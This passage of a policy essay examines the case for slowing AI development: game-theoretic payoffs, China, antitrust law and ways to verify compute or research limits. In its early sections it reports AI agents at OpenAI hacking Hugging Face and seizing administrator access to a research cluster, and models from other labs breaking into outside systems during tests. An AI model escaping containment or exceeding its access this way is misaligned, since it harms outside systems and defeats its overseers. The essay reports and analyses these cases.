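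Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a different lesson from the incident. He said in a comment published with OpenAI's disclosure that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, and that every defender needs broad access to AI. His own staff had lacked that access when they tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them. They instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Willison thinks that restrictions meant to make people safer may be putting them at greater risk.

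According to Astral Codex Ten, Delangue also asked for radical transparency and $100 million to help Hugging Face's community build defenses. The blog supports both requests but notes that Hugging Face benefits when open models become more popular. It also objects to posts, some of which Delangue shared, that credited GLM-5.2 with a heroic defense, since the model only analyzed the records after the attack. That criticism is fair, but the blog goes too far when it suggests that nobody stopped the attack, because OpenAI says Hugging Face's security team did.

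Others besides Hugging Face also support stronger defenses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on another open letter in August, whose signatories predicted a growing number of complicated AI-driven cyberattacks within months. They urged AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure access to AI, money and training.

The incident supports the case for better security more directly than the case for slowing down. OpenAI already had monitors that might well have caught the agents, and one of its teams had seen warning signs six weeks before the attack. The company could have fixed both problems without any international agreement. The case for slowing the whole industry also depends on the claim that companies neglect such precautions because they are racing each other. In its account, OpenAI attributes the incident to gaps in monitoring and in how staff passed on warnings,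 not to competition. But it also says that the new controls have come at significant cost and delayed its research, which would give a company in a close race a reason to put them off.

Wider access to AI would help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and then anyone could run such agents without monitoring. Delangue would take that as a reason to equip defenders now, and many signatories would take it as a reason to seek more time, though a government could do both.

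What happened inside OpenAI is closer to the signatories' main fear than the attack on Hugging Face is. Between July 13 and July 19, the agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A company that automates its research will have to deliberately give AI systems a lot of control over such machines. OpenAI also never meant to release the main model, so monitoring releases would have missed it.

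### Similar cases at other companies

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Anthropic had also found escapes by its own models. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

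CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. None of these cases was public when the first 1,134 people signed, so they can't have prompted the statement.

By September, the four companies that employed almost all the signatories had each confirmed at least one break-in by their own models, which makes it harder to blame the July incident on carelessness at OpenAI alone. Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's cases. But if four of the richest and most expert companies in the industry all failed to contain their models within a few months of each other, containment is probably difficult at the speed they were working.

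## Why do the signatories say no company can slow down alone?

The signatories argue that a company that left the race because it thought racing was making it careless would lose its position without making anyone much safer, because its rivals would carry on. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition rewards whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk", and his colleague Leo Gao wrote that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. Simple game theory shows when this argument holds and why the remedy depends on how much a company would gain by racing alone.

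### The argument as a game

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented scores for how much each company likes an outcome, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So both race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each by slowing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

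The payoff of 4 for racing alone is doubtful. It would be right if the company that raced alone could benefit from winning, but the signatories fear systems that nobody can control, and such a system would endanger the company that built it along with everyone else. Suppose this danger lowers the payoff to 2.5.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2.5 |
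| **A races** | A gets 2.5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Now A does best by copying B. If B slows, A prefers to slow (3 against 2.5), and if B races, A prefers to race (2 against 1). This is an assurance game, and what A does depends on what it expects of B. If *p* is the chance that B slows, A's average payoffs are:

slowing: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

racing: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Slowing is better only when *p* is above two thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to slow will therefore race, even though it would much prefer that both slow.

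Verification can fix that. If an outside inspector could show A that B had slowed, *p* would rise to nearly 1 and A would want to slow too. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof alone would achieve nothing, because a company that knows its rival has slowed still gains by racing. There would also have to be a penalty for racing. Any penalty worth more than 1 point would make slowing the better choice, but if inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be worth more than 2.

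Real companies also face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a one-time prisoner's dilemma. A company that breaks a deal gains 1 point per round until its rival notices and starts racing too, then loses 1 point per round. If the rival notices after one round, keeping the deal is the better choice for any company that values each round at least half as much as the one before. If the rival needs three rounds to notice, the threshold rises from half to about 80 percent. Fast detection therefore helps here too, as long as companies care about later rounds. A company that expected a few months of secret racing to give it an unbeatable lead through recursive self-improvement would have little reason to. Agreements should therefore be easier to keep before AI research is fully automated than when that happens.

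### Which game are the companies playing?

Axios called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but anyone who slowed alone would risk defeat. That description fits both tables, since slowing alone is the worst outcome in each. The two games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI mostly talk as if they were in an assurance game. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Someone who believes that should not expect to benefit from winning the race alone. In the same essay, he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin,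 2026) reports that Altman promised to match this. A company in an assurance game would copy a rival's restraint in this way. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so it is weak evidence of what either company would do when the stakes were higher.

Other executives may see less danger and so place more value on racing alone. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) expects that AI companies won't form a cartel, because Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to join one and cutthroat competition seems to come naturally to technology executives. One such company can be enough to prevent a slowdown, because if B races no matter what A does, A's best response is to race too, however frightened A is.

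The number of companies matters too. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of slowing, and a single racer would ruin the benefit for everyone. The chance that all four slow is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is just under the two-thirds threshold. A company could therefore race even if it thought each rival was very likely to slow.

The signatories overstate their case a little if they mean that no company can exercise any restraint on its own. Mowshowitz thinks that moving resources from capabilities into alignment would be "selfishly good" for each company, because customers would buy more from a developer they trusted. In his second essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company spreads to the others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and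 says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He also writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

Such effects raise the payoff of slowing alone. If that payoff were 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold in the assurance game would fall from two thirds to one half. That would make it easier for a company to slow down first, but it's hard to believe that recruits and customers would reward a company for falling a year behind, so the signatories are probably right that no company can slow down that much alone.

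The best guess is that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI are in something like an assurance game with each other, while at least one competitor may not be. If so, verification alone might be enough for a deal between those two companies, but an industry-wide deal would also need penalties, and probably a government to impose them.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The signatories wrote that countries are under the same pressure as companies. Alex Zhao of OpenAI, quoted by Axios, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The US government also has an economic reason not to slow down, since about 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

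How much a slowdown would hurt the US depends on the size of its lead. David Sacks, who was the White House "AI czar" until March, said in June that the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". He was arguing against an agency that would approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. His figure is rough and comes from an advocate, but it is useful for estimating how much of the lead a slowdown would use up.

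If Chinese developers advanced as fast as American companies would have without a slowdown, each month of delay would shorten the American lead by a month. If American companies slowed to half speed, they would lose a lead of six to nine months in 12 to 18 months. If they paused completely, they would lose it in six to nine. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for work on alignment, which would shorten the lead by 12 to 24 months, more than Sacks thinks the US has. If Sacks is even roughly right, the US can't safely delay that long unless China slows as well, either by agreement or because it lacks the chips. Amodei's plan relies on both, since he wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls.

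Slowing down could set American companies back less than this. Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from if those models came out later. The signatories were also writing about slowing an acceleration. If automation had doubled the pace of American companies while Chinese companies still advanced at the old pace, the American companies could return to that pace without losing their existing lead. But the evidence for a doubling comes from Anthropic alone, and Chinese companies can automate their research too.

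Open-weight models make it harder to justify slowing down. Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models are catching up and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. No agreement can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If American companies stopped at a dangerous level of capability, open models might reach the same level some months later, and stopping would have gained only those months. But winning is also less valuable when a close follower gives its models away. A country that wins by a few months before the rest of the world catches up for free gains less than the 4 in the first table suggests.

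Critics of a slowdown consider the danger from China decisive. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) agrees with President Trump that AI is a race the US has to win. Amodei shares part of this view. One reason he gives for calling a pause infeasible is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Others argue that an uncontrolled race would have no winner. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in his comment that if countries race to the bottom, probably "no nation will win, and we will all lose together". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy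 and alliances. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh them, he doubts that the US would still control it.

Bauschard's last point is hard for Amodei to answer, because Amodei's case for slowing down rests on only a chance that developers will lose control. If they keep control, who leads could matter a great deal. The China objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by the US alone, but much weaker against the July statement, whose signatories asked for an international effort and for tools that both countries could use.

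Getting China to agree is a separate problem. Amodei wants pacing that preserves the American lead, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the tables, slowing together might be worth only 1.5 to the country that is behind, less than the 2 it gets from racing. Salib concludes that the US must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. A threat would make refusing worse for China, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that pacing is just another way to hold their country back. An offer that lets China gain some ground might be easier to accept, but Leavy and Sacks would oppose it.

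### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Antitrust law might prevent American companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they all wanted to. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he signed in July. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted the US to be "a giant" in AI without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating.

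The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts normally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, which means they presume the harm and do not consider justifications, even good ones. Competitors who agree to delay a model or stop developing it are limiting output, at least on the face of it.

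Felstead applies this to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in 2023. In each version, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if one model fails, other developers also pause work on similar models until adequate safeguards are in place.

| Arrangement | Why the companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
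| Pausing agreement | A contract between them requires it | High, and a court might treat it as illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each has promised the same auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders them to | None |

The companies could argue in court that the *per se* rule should not apply. Judges sometimes decline to apply it to a kind of arrangement they have little experience with, or to an industry whose product could not exist without some cooperation. The usual example of such an industry is sport, where teams have to agree on rules before they can compete. AI companies could argue that pausing for safety is similarly unfamiliar to courts or that their product requires it, but the second claim would be hard to defend because they have sold AI models for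 years without such an agreement.

Cooperation carries much less antitrust risk when each company remains free to set its own pace. Felstead's examples include testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and alignment methods, and writing common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Such projects don't limit output, so a court would most likely apply the rule of reason, provided the companies did not also exchange prices or release plans. Good intentions alone would not protect them, and an agreement between two companies on a minimum price for their safest models could still be illegal price fixing even if its purpose was to pay for safety research.

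An antitrust waiver would allow the companies to negotiate a common speed limit without fear of prosecution or lawsuits. It could also help with the prisoner's dilemma, because courts could enforce the penalties in a legal contract but generally won't enforce an illegal one. Only Congress could grant a waiver that gave much protection, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases, and a promise from the Justice Department would not stop them. Even then it would cover only American law, and Constantin notes that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for the same thing. A waiver also wouldn't require anyone to slow down, whereas a law that set the limit directly would, and the companies would need no waiver to obey it.

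It is unclear how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei described a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. A broad exemption could also protect deals that have little to do with safety.

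### "So you can form a cartel"

Sacks answered Amodei and Altman on September 13. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier, but to ask for nothing in return. The easiest way to avoid superintelligence, he wrote, was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) also quotes his warning that holding out for special rules would show that their whole campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

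He expanded on this in a Bloomberg interview the next day, the same day Trump dismissed fears of runaway AI. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he said that making safe products is a company's basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. He agreed with Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies should be liable for their models. He was also open to limited transparency and auditing rules if the auditors were truly independent. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

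Sacks was right that a company needs no permission to slow down by itself. But his advice that the two companies "agree" not to build superintelligence is legally dangerous, because Section 1 covers agreements between competitors. If each company decided on its own, it would again face the problem shown in the tables. His position is also hard to reconcile with his warning in June that every month counts against China, unless he did not expect the companies to take his advice.

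People who favor pacing may underrate liability. A company that expects to pay for the damage its models do gains less from racing alone, and if the expected payments are large enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, and in the worst cases no one would be left to sue. Product liability is also designed for products that companies sell, and the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale, although other kinds of lawsuit might apply.

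At about the time of Sacks's post, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) agrees with Sacks that the request for an exemption is "a ruse" and argues that the companies can structure their safety talks without one. That argument is plausible for talks about testing and incidents, but much less so for talks about a shared limit on the pace of development.

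Companies that agree to slow down together can face antitrust lawsuits. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) notes that the alleged deal could have harmed paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they do not claim the safety concerns are fake and have no leaked documents. They rely on the executives' own statements and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

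The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Rivals who merely follow each other's example do not break Section 1, and Altman's promise to match Anthropic could be an example of that. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the defendants, though working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to slow down. Whether or not the plaintiffs win, the case will make companies more careful about what they say. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky, which gives other executives a reason not to raise the question.

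### Could employees promise to stop together?

Employees could try to get around this problem with a conditional pledge, a promise that takes effect only if enough other people make it. A researcher might promise to stop working on automated AI research once half the employees at each leading company had promised the same. Nobody is publicly known to have organized such a pledge, but the idea follows naturally from the signatories' argument.

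The pledge takes effect only if enough people sign, so nobody has to go first. If too few sign, everyone keeps racing and gets 2. If enough sign, they slow down together and get 3. Nobody ends up slowing down alone, which is worth 1, so someone who would like a joint slowdown loses nothing by signing. Once the pledge took effect, the signatories would want to keep their word in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would be tempted to break it, so someone would have to check on them.

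Employees' incentives may also be closer to those of an assurance game than their employers' are, because employees share fully in the danger but receive only a small part of the profits. That part can still be worth a fortune to an employee who holds company stock.

A pledge would be far harder to organize than the statement. By the first-day estimates, reaching half of the staff would take about five times as many signatures at Anthropic and 15 times as many at OpenAI, and people could lose their jobs over it. The organizers would need to confirm who had signed without exposing them to their managers, and to define the forbidden work clearly enough that people could not get around the pledge by renaming their projects. Employees in China would have to join, or the pledge would face the same objection as any other American slowdown. US antitrust law exempts much collective action by workers,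 but a court might not extend that exemption to a pledge across rival companies to hold back their products, especially if executives signed it.

Employees' bargaining power may not last either. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August. As that share grows, a company can lose more researchers and keep going, so a pledge to stop work would put less pressure on it in 2027 than today.

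## How could a slowdown be measured and verified?

The signatories asked for technical tools but did not name any. Researchers have proposed dozens, though few are ready to use. Inspectors could enforce a limit on large training runs fairly soon if governments let them into AI companies and data centers. A limit on automated research would be much harder to check, because the research needs fewer chips and looks a lot like ordinary use of AI.

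### What would a slowdown limit?

In an August report on the employees' request, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when developers build models above a certain level of capability. IFP would instead set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and compute into safety work or into bringing existing AI to more people. AI might still improve much faster under IFP's version than it does today.

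| Limit on | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | New models that need far more compute than earlier ones | Better algorithms, many small experiments, and AI agents doing research |
| A company's total compute | Anything that uses a lot of chips, including agents | Research that the company protects by serving fewer customers |
| Use of AI in AI research | The acceleration that worries the signatories | Research disguised as ordinary programming |
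| Rate of capability gain | Faster progress from any cause | Skills that the tests don't cover, and gains that a company hides |
| Release of models | Public access to dangerous capabilities | Whatever a company does with models it keeps to itself |

The most detailed proposals are for limits on training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements. Four set a strict ceiling on the compute for one training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The toughest also limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations.

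A limit on the use of AI in research is closest to what the signatories asked for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests capping how long agents may work on their own and monitoring how much compute a company uses to run models internally. Inspectors could also stop AI systems from starting training runs. These rules are specific enough to check, but someone would still have to decide which work counts as AI research, which would not be easy at a company where AI writes most of the code.

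### How counting chips bounds a training run

A training run can't use more operations than its chips are able to perform in the time available:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages, and the run uses 40 percent of that capacity:

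10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

An inspector who knows the number and type of chips and the dates doesn't need to trust the company's figure of 40 percent, because even at full capacity the chips could not have performed more than 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. But chips work faster when they use less precise numbers, so an agreement would have to specify how to count operations.

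The same formula gives the time a secret project would need to exceed each proposed limit. The table again assumes H100-like chips running at 40 percent of capacity, and the second column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Chips | How easy the site is to find | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-meter container | 289 days | 8 years | 800 years |
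| 1,000 | Has cooling like a hotel's or a hospital's | 29 days | 289 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually find it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A strict limit is much harder to enforce than a loose one. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in a month, while a site small enough to escape notice would need decades to exceed a limit of 10²⁷. But the 10²⁷ limit would allow training runs more than 30 times as large as the one in the example.

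### Why that does not bound automated research

AI agents doing research run mostly on *inference* compute, which companies use to run existing models. If a model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and the 10,000 chips spend a tenth of their capacity on this, they would produce 5 million tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second each, 100,000 agents could work continuously, and a limit on training runs would not cover any of their work.

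The agents would also have to test their ideas, but many of the tests are small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. About half of these innovations took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ operations. The training run in the example used enough compute for about 30,000 projects of that size. Each would fall below even the strictest proposal's threshold for monitoring, which is 10²² operations.

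Compute limits would still hinder automated research somewhat. Scher, who works at MIRI, notes that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A company under a limit could not test those ideas properly. But it could save up promising ideas and try them all when the limit ended, so progress might jump after a slowdown.

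*The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, concludes that inference would need monitoring too once catastrophically dangerous systems existed. Inspectors would either look for prohibited work, including AI research, or verify that the chips ran only approved models. Many AI companies already scan what their models read and write for prohibited uses, and Scher expects they could add AI research to the list without much trouble. They would find it far harder to prove to an outsider that the scan covered every chip and that nobody had disguised the work.

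### Finding and counting the chips

Every compute limit depends on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a central register in which owners list each chip and its location and record each sale. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds reports from chip makers and sellers, which a regulator could compare with the owners' entries.

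A register would work well for new chips because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC produces almost all advanced AI chips, ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies supply the specialized memory. The register would need no new technology and would reveal little beyond who owns how many chips.

Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, but that would still leave on the order of a million chips untraced, enough to fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

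Location checks could show whether a registered chip has moved. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. The check reveals roughly where the chip is, but nothing about its work. However, someone who extracted the key could answer from anywhere, and many older chips lack the necessary security features.

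Data center operators could also report how their chips are used, with meters to check the reports. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while the work of serving customers rises and falls during the day. IFP describes devices that would infer the type of work from a few measurements, such as power draw, without the company's data leaving the building. These meters might distinguish training from inference, but power draw alone would hardly distinguish an AI agent designing a new model from one fixing a customer's website.

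*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data entering or leaving a group of chips. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, which inspectors can later use to confirm that a company has shown them the original data. Unlike power readings, this would give inspectors evidence about the content of the work, but they would still need a way to decide whether the work had broken the rules.

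None of these checks would find an undeclared site. Satellites can spot large data centers by their cooling equipment, and one automated classifier found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, the power that about 10,000 H100s need. It missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that was hiding a site might be able to conceal 10,000 chips, and perhaps even 100,000.

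### Checking what the chips do

A secure component on a chip could log the chip's work, for example by counting operations or identifying the model, and sign the log so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. In principle, this is the ideal method, since it would prove a specific claim and reveal nothing else. Nvidia already sells chips with a related feature, Confidential Computing, but IFP thinks verification would need a more robust version.

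The weakness is that the owner has physical access to the chip. AI Frontiers mentions that a government could extract the keys or use a laser to flip individual bits. Scher compares one version of the idea, chips that run only approved models, to copy protection on digital films and music, which has a poor record. On-chip records may soon be good enough for monitoring a company that fears a lawsuit, but probably not a hostile state with years to study the hardware.

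Inspectors can check a company's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The company saves copies of the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a fingerprint of each. Later, the inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next with the declared code and data, and compare the results. If the company had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, checking one would have a 5 percent chance of finding a falsified interval, and checking 60 would raise the chance to 95 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

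A match is good evidence that the company trained the declared model in the declared way, and it accounts for the time the chips spent doing so. It proves nothing about chips the inspectors don't know about. Repeated runs rarely match exactly, because tiny rounding differences add up, so inspectors would have to tolerate small discrepancies that a dishonest company might exploit.

The method would expose a company's secrets if people did the checking, because they would need the code, the data and the model. IFP suggests giving the job to a trusted AI inspector, which would examine the material, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory of everything else. Both sides would have to trust the inspector's judgment, which would be difficult while developers are still struggling to make their own models reliable.

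IFP considers none of these technologies mature and estimates that, even by a generous count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. A good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. One of IFP's better ideas is a contest in which teams would get small clusters, make mock agreements with each other and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. This would be a much more useful test than a demonstration on a cooperative company, because an agreement between rivals has to work even when someone is trying to break it.

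### Inspectors and whistleblowers

AI Frontiers argues that a slowdown could begin without any of this technology. Under its *whole-lab inspection* proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine the hardware and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything. Many companies already log most of this information for their own purposes. Embedded evaluators at American companies would have similar access, but would not be working for a rival government.

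Inspectors are the best available check on automated research, because they could ask what the largest computing jobs were for and who or what had started them. The approach has precedents. Scher notes that the US has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member country can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, which has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power.

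Official inspections would expose an enormous amount of secret research. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies already leak so much that inspections wouldn't change a great deal. But an inspector who can read all of a company's research would learn more than a spy who steals some of it. The country that was behind would also learn more than it gave away, so an American government that wanted to preserve its lead would have good reason to refuse, even if it wanted a slowdown.

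AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades. But Anthropic acknowledged in June that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Inspectors inside the declared companies would not find a separate project elsewhere, so AI Frontiers proposes combining inspections with chip records, satellite images and electricity data.

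IFP mostly agrees about what is possible now. It thinks the US could enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action, without any new technology, but that a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. IFP warns that without more precise tools, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing".

Whistleblowers might reveal a secret project that satellites had missed. Scher recommends anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and financial rewards. The US already pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could set up a similar scheme quickly and without exposing many trade secrets. But a lack of reports would not prove that everyone was complying. Automation will also make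 whistleblowers less useful, because a project that relies on AI agents needs fewer people who could report it.

### Can anyone measure the speed of progress itself?

An agreement could limit how fast capabilities improve, instead of limiting chips or activities. Anthropic's safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, already has a threshold for the pace of improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the policy's definition of a doubled pace, a year with as much progress as "one would see in two years at baseline".

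Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", but it was unclear whether that meant faster progress in AI or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the overall progress of AI capabilities, which is the more demanding standard.

A doubled pace meets the threshold only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. A company could also meet the threshold with a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, but Anthropic doesn't think it is close to having one.

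These conditions help prevent false alarms. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. A rule based only on doubling would have been triggered then, even though AI was doing very little AI research. But when a rule depends on the cause of the acceleration, a company and an inspector can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold.

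Anthropic's recent statements show how difficult the judgment is. On October 26, in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On November 9, it published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress.

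The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Forecasts make sense in an early warning, since a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research that caused it. But they would be a poor basis for an agreement between rivals, because outsiders can't verify them. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or when it expects them, and it withheld its forecasts from the public version of METR's assessment.

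Even measurements of past progress are too imprecise for strict enforcement. METR thought Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. An inspector enforcing a limit of twice the old pace could not have told whether the company had broken it. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra concluded from METR's November report that Anthropic had since crossed it, and the company announced this several days later. According to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

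Surveys of researchers' productivity would not show whether progress had doubled, because nobody knows how large a productivity gain that would take. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that it would take roughly ten times the gain the company had observed, or about a 40-fold gain. Redwood guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times faster. If staff were ten times as productive, progress would be far from doubling by Anthropic's estimate but would have well more than doubled by Redwood's.

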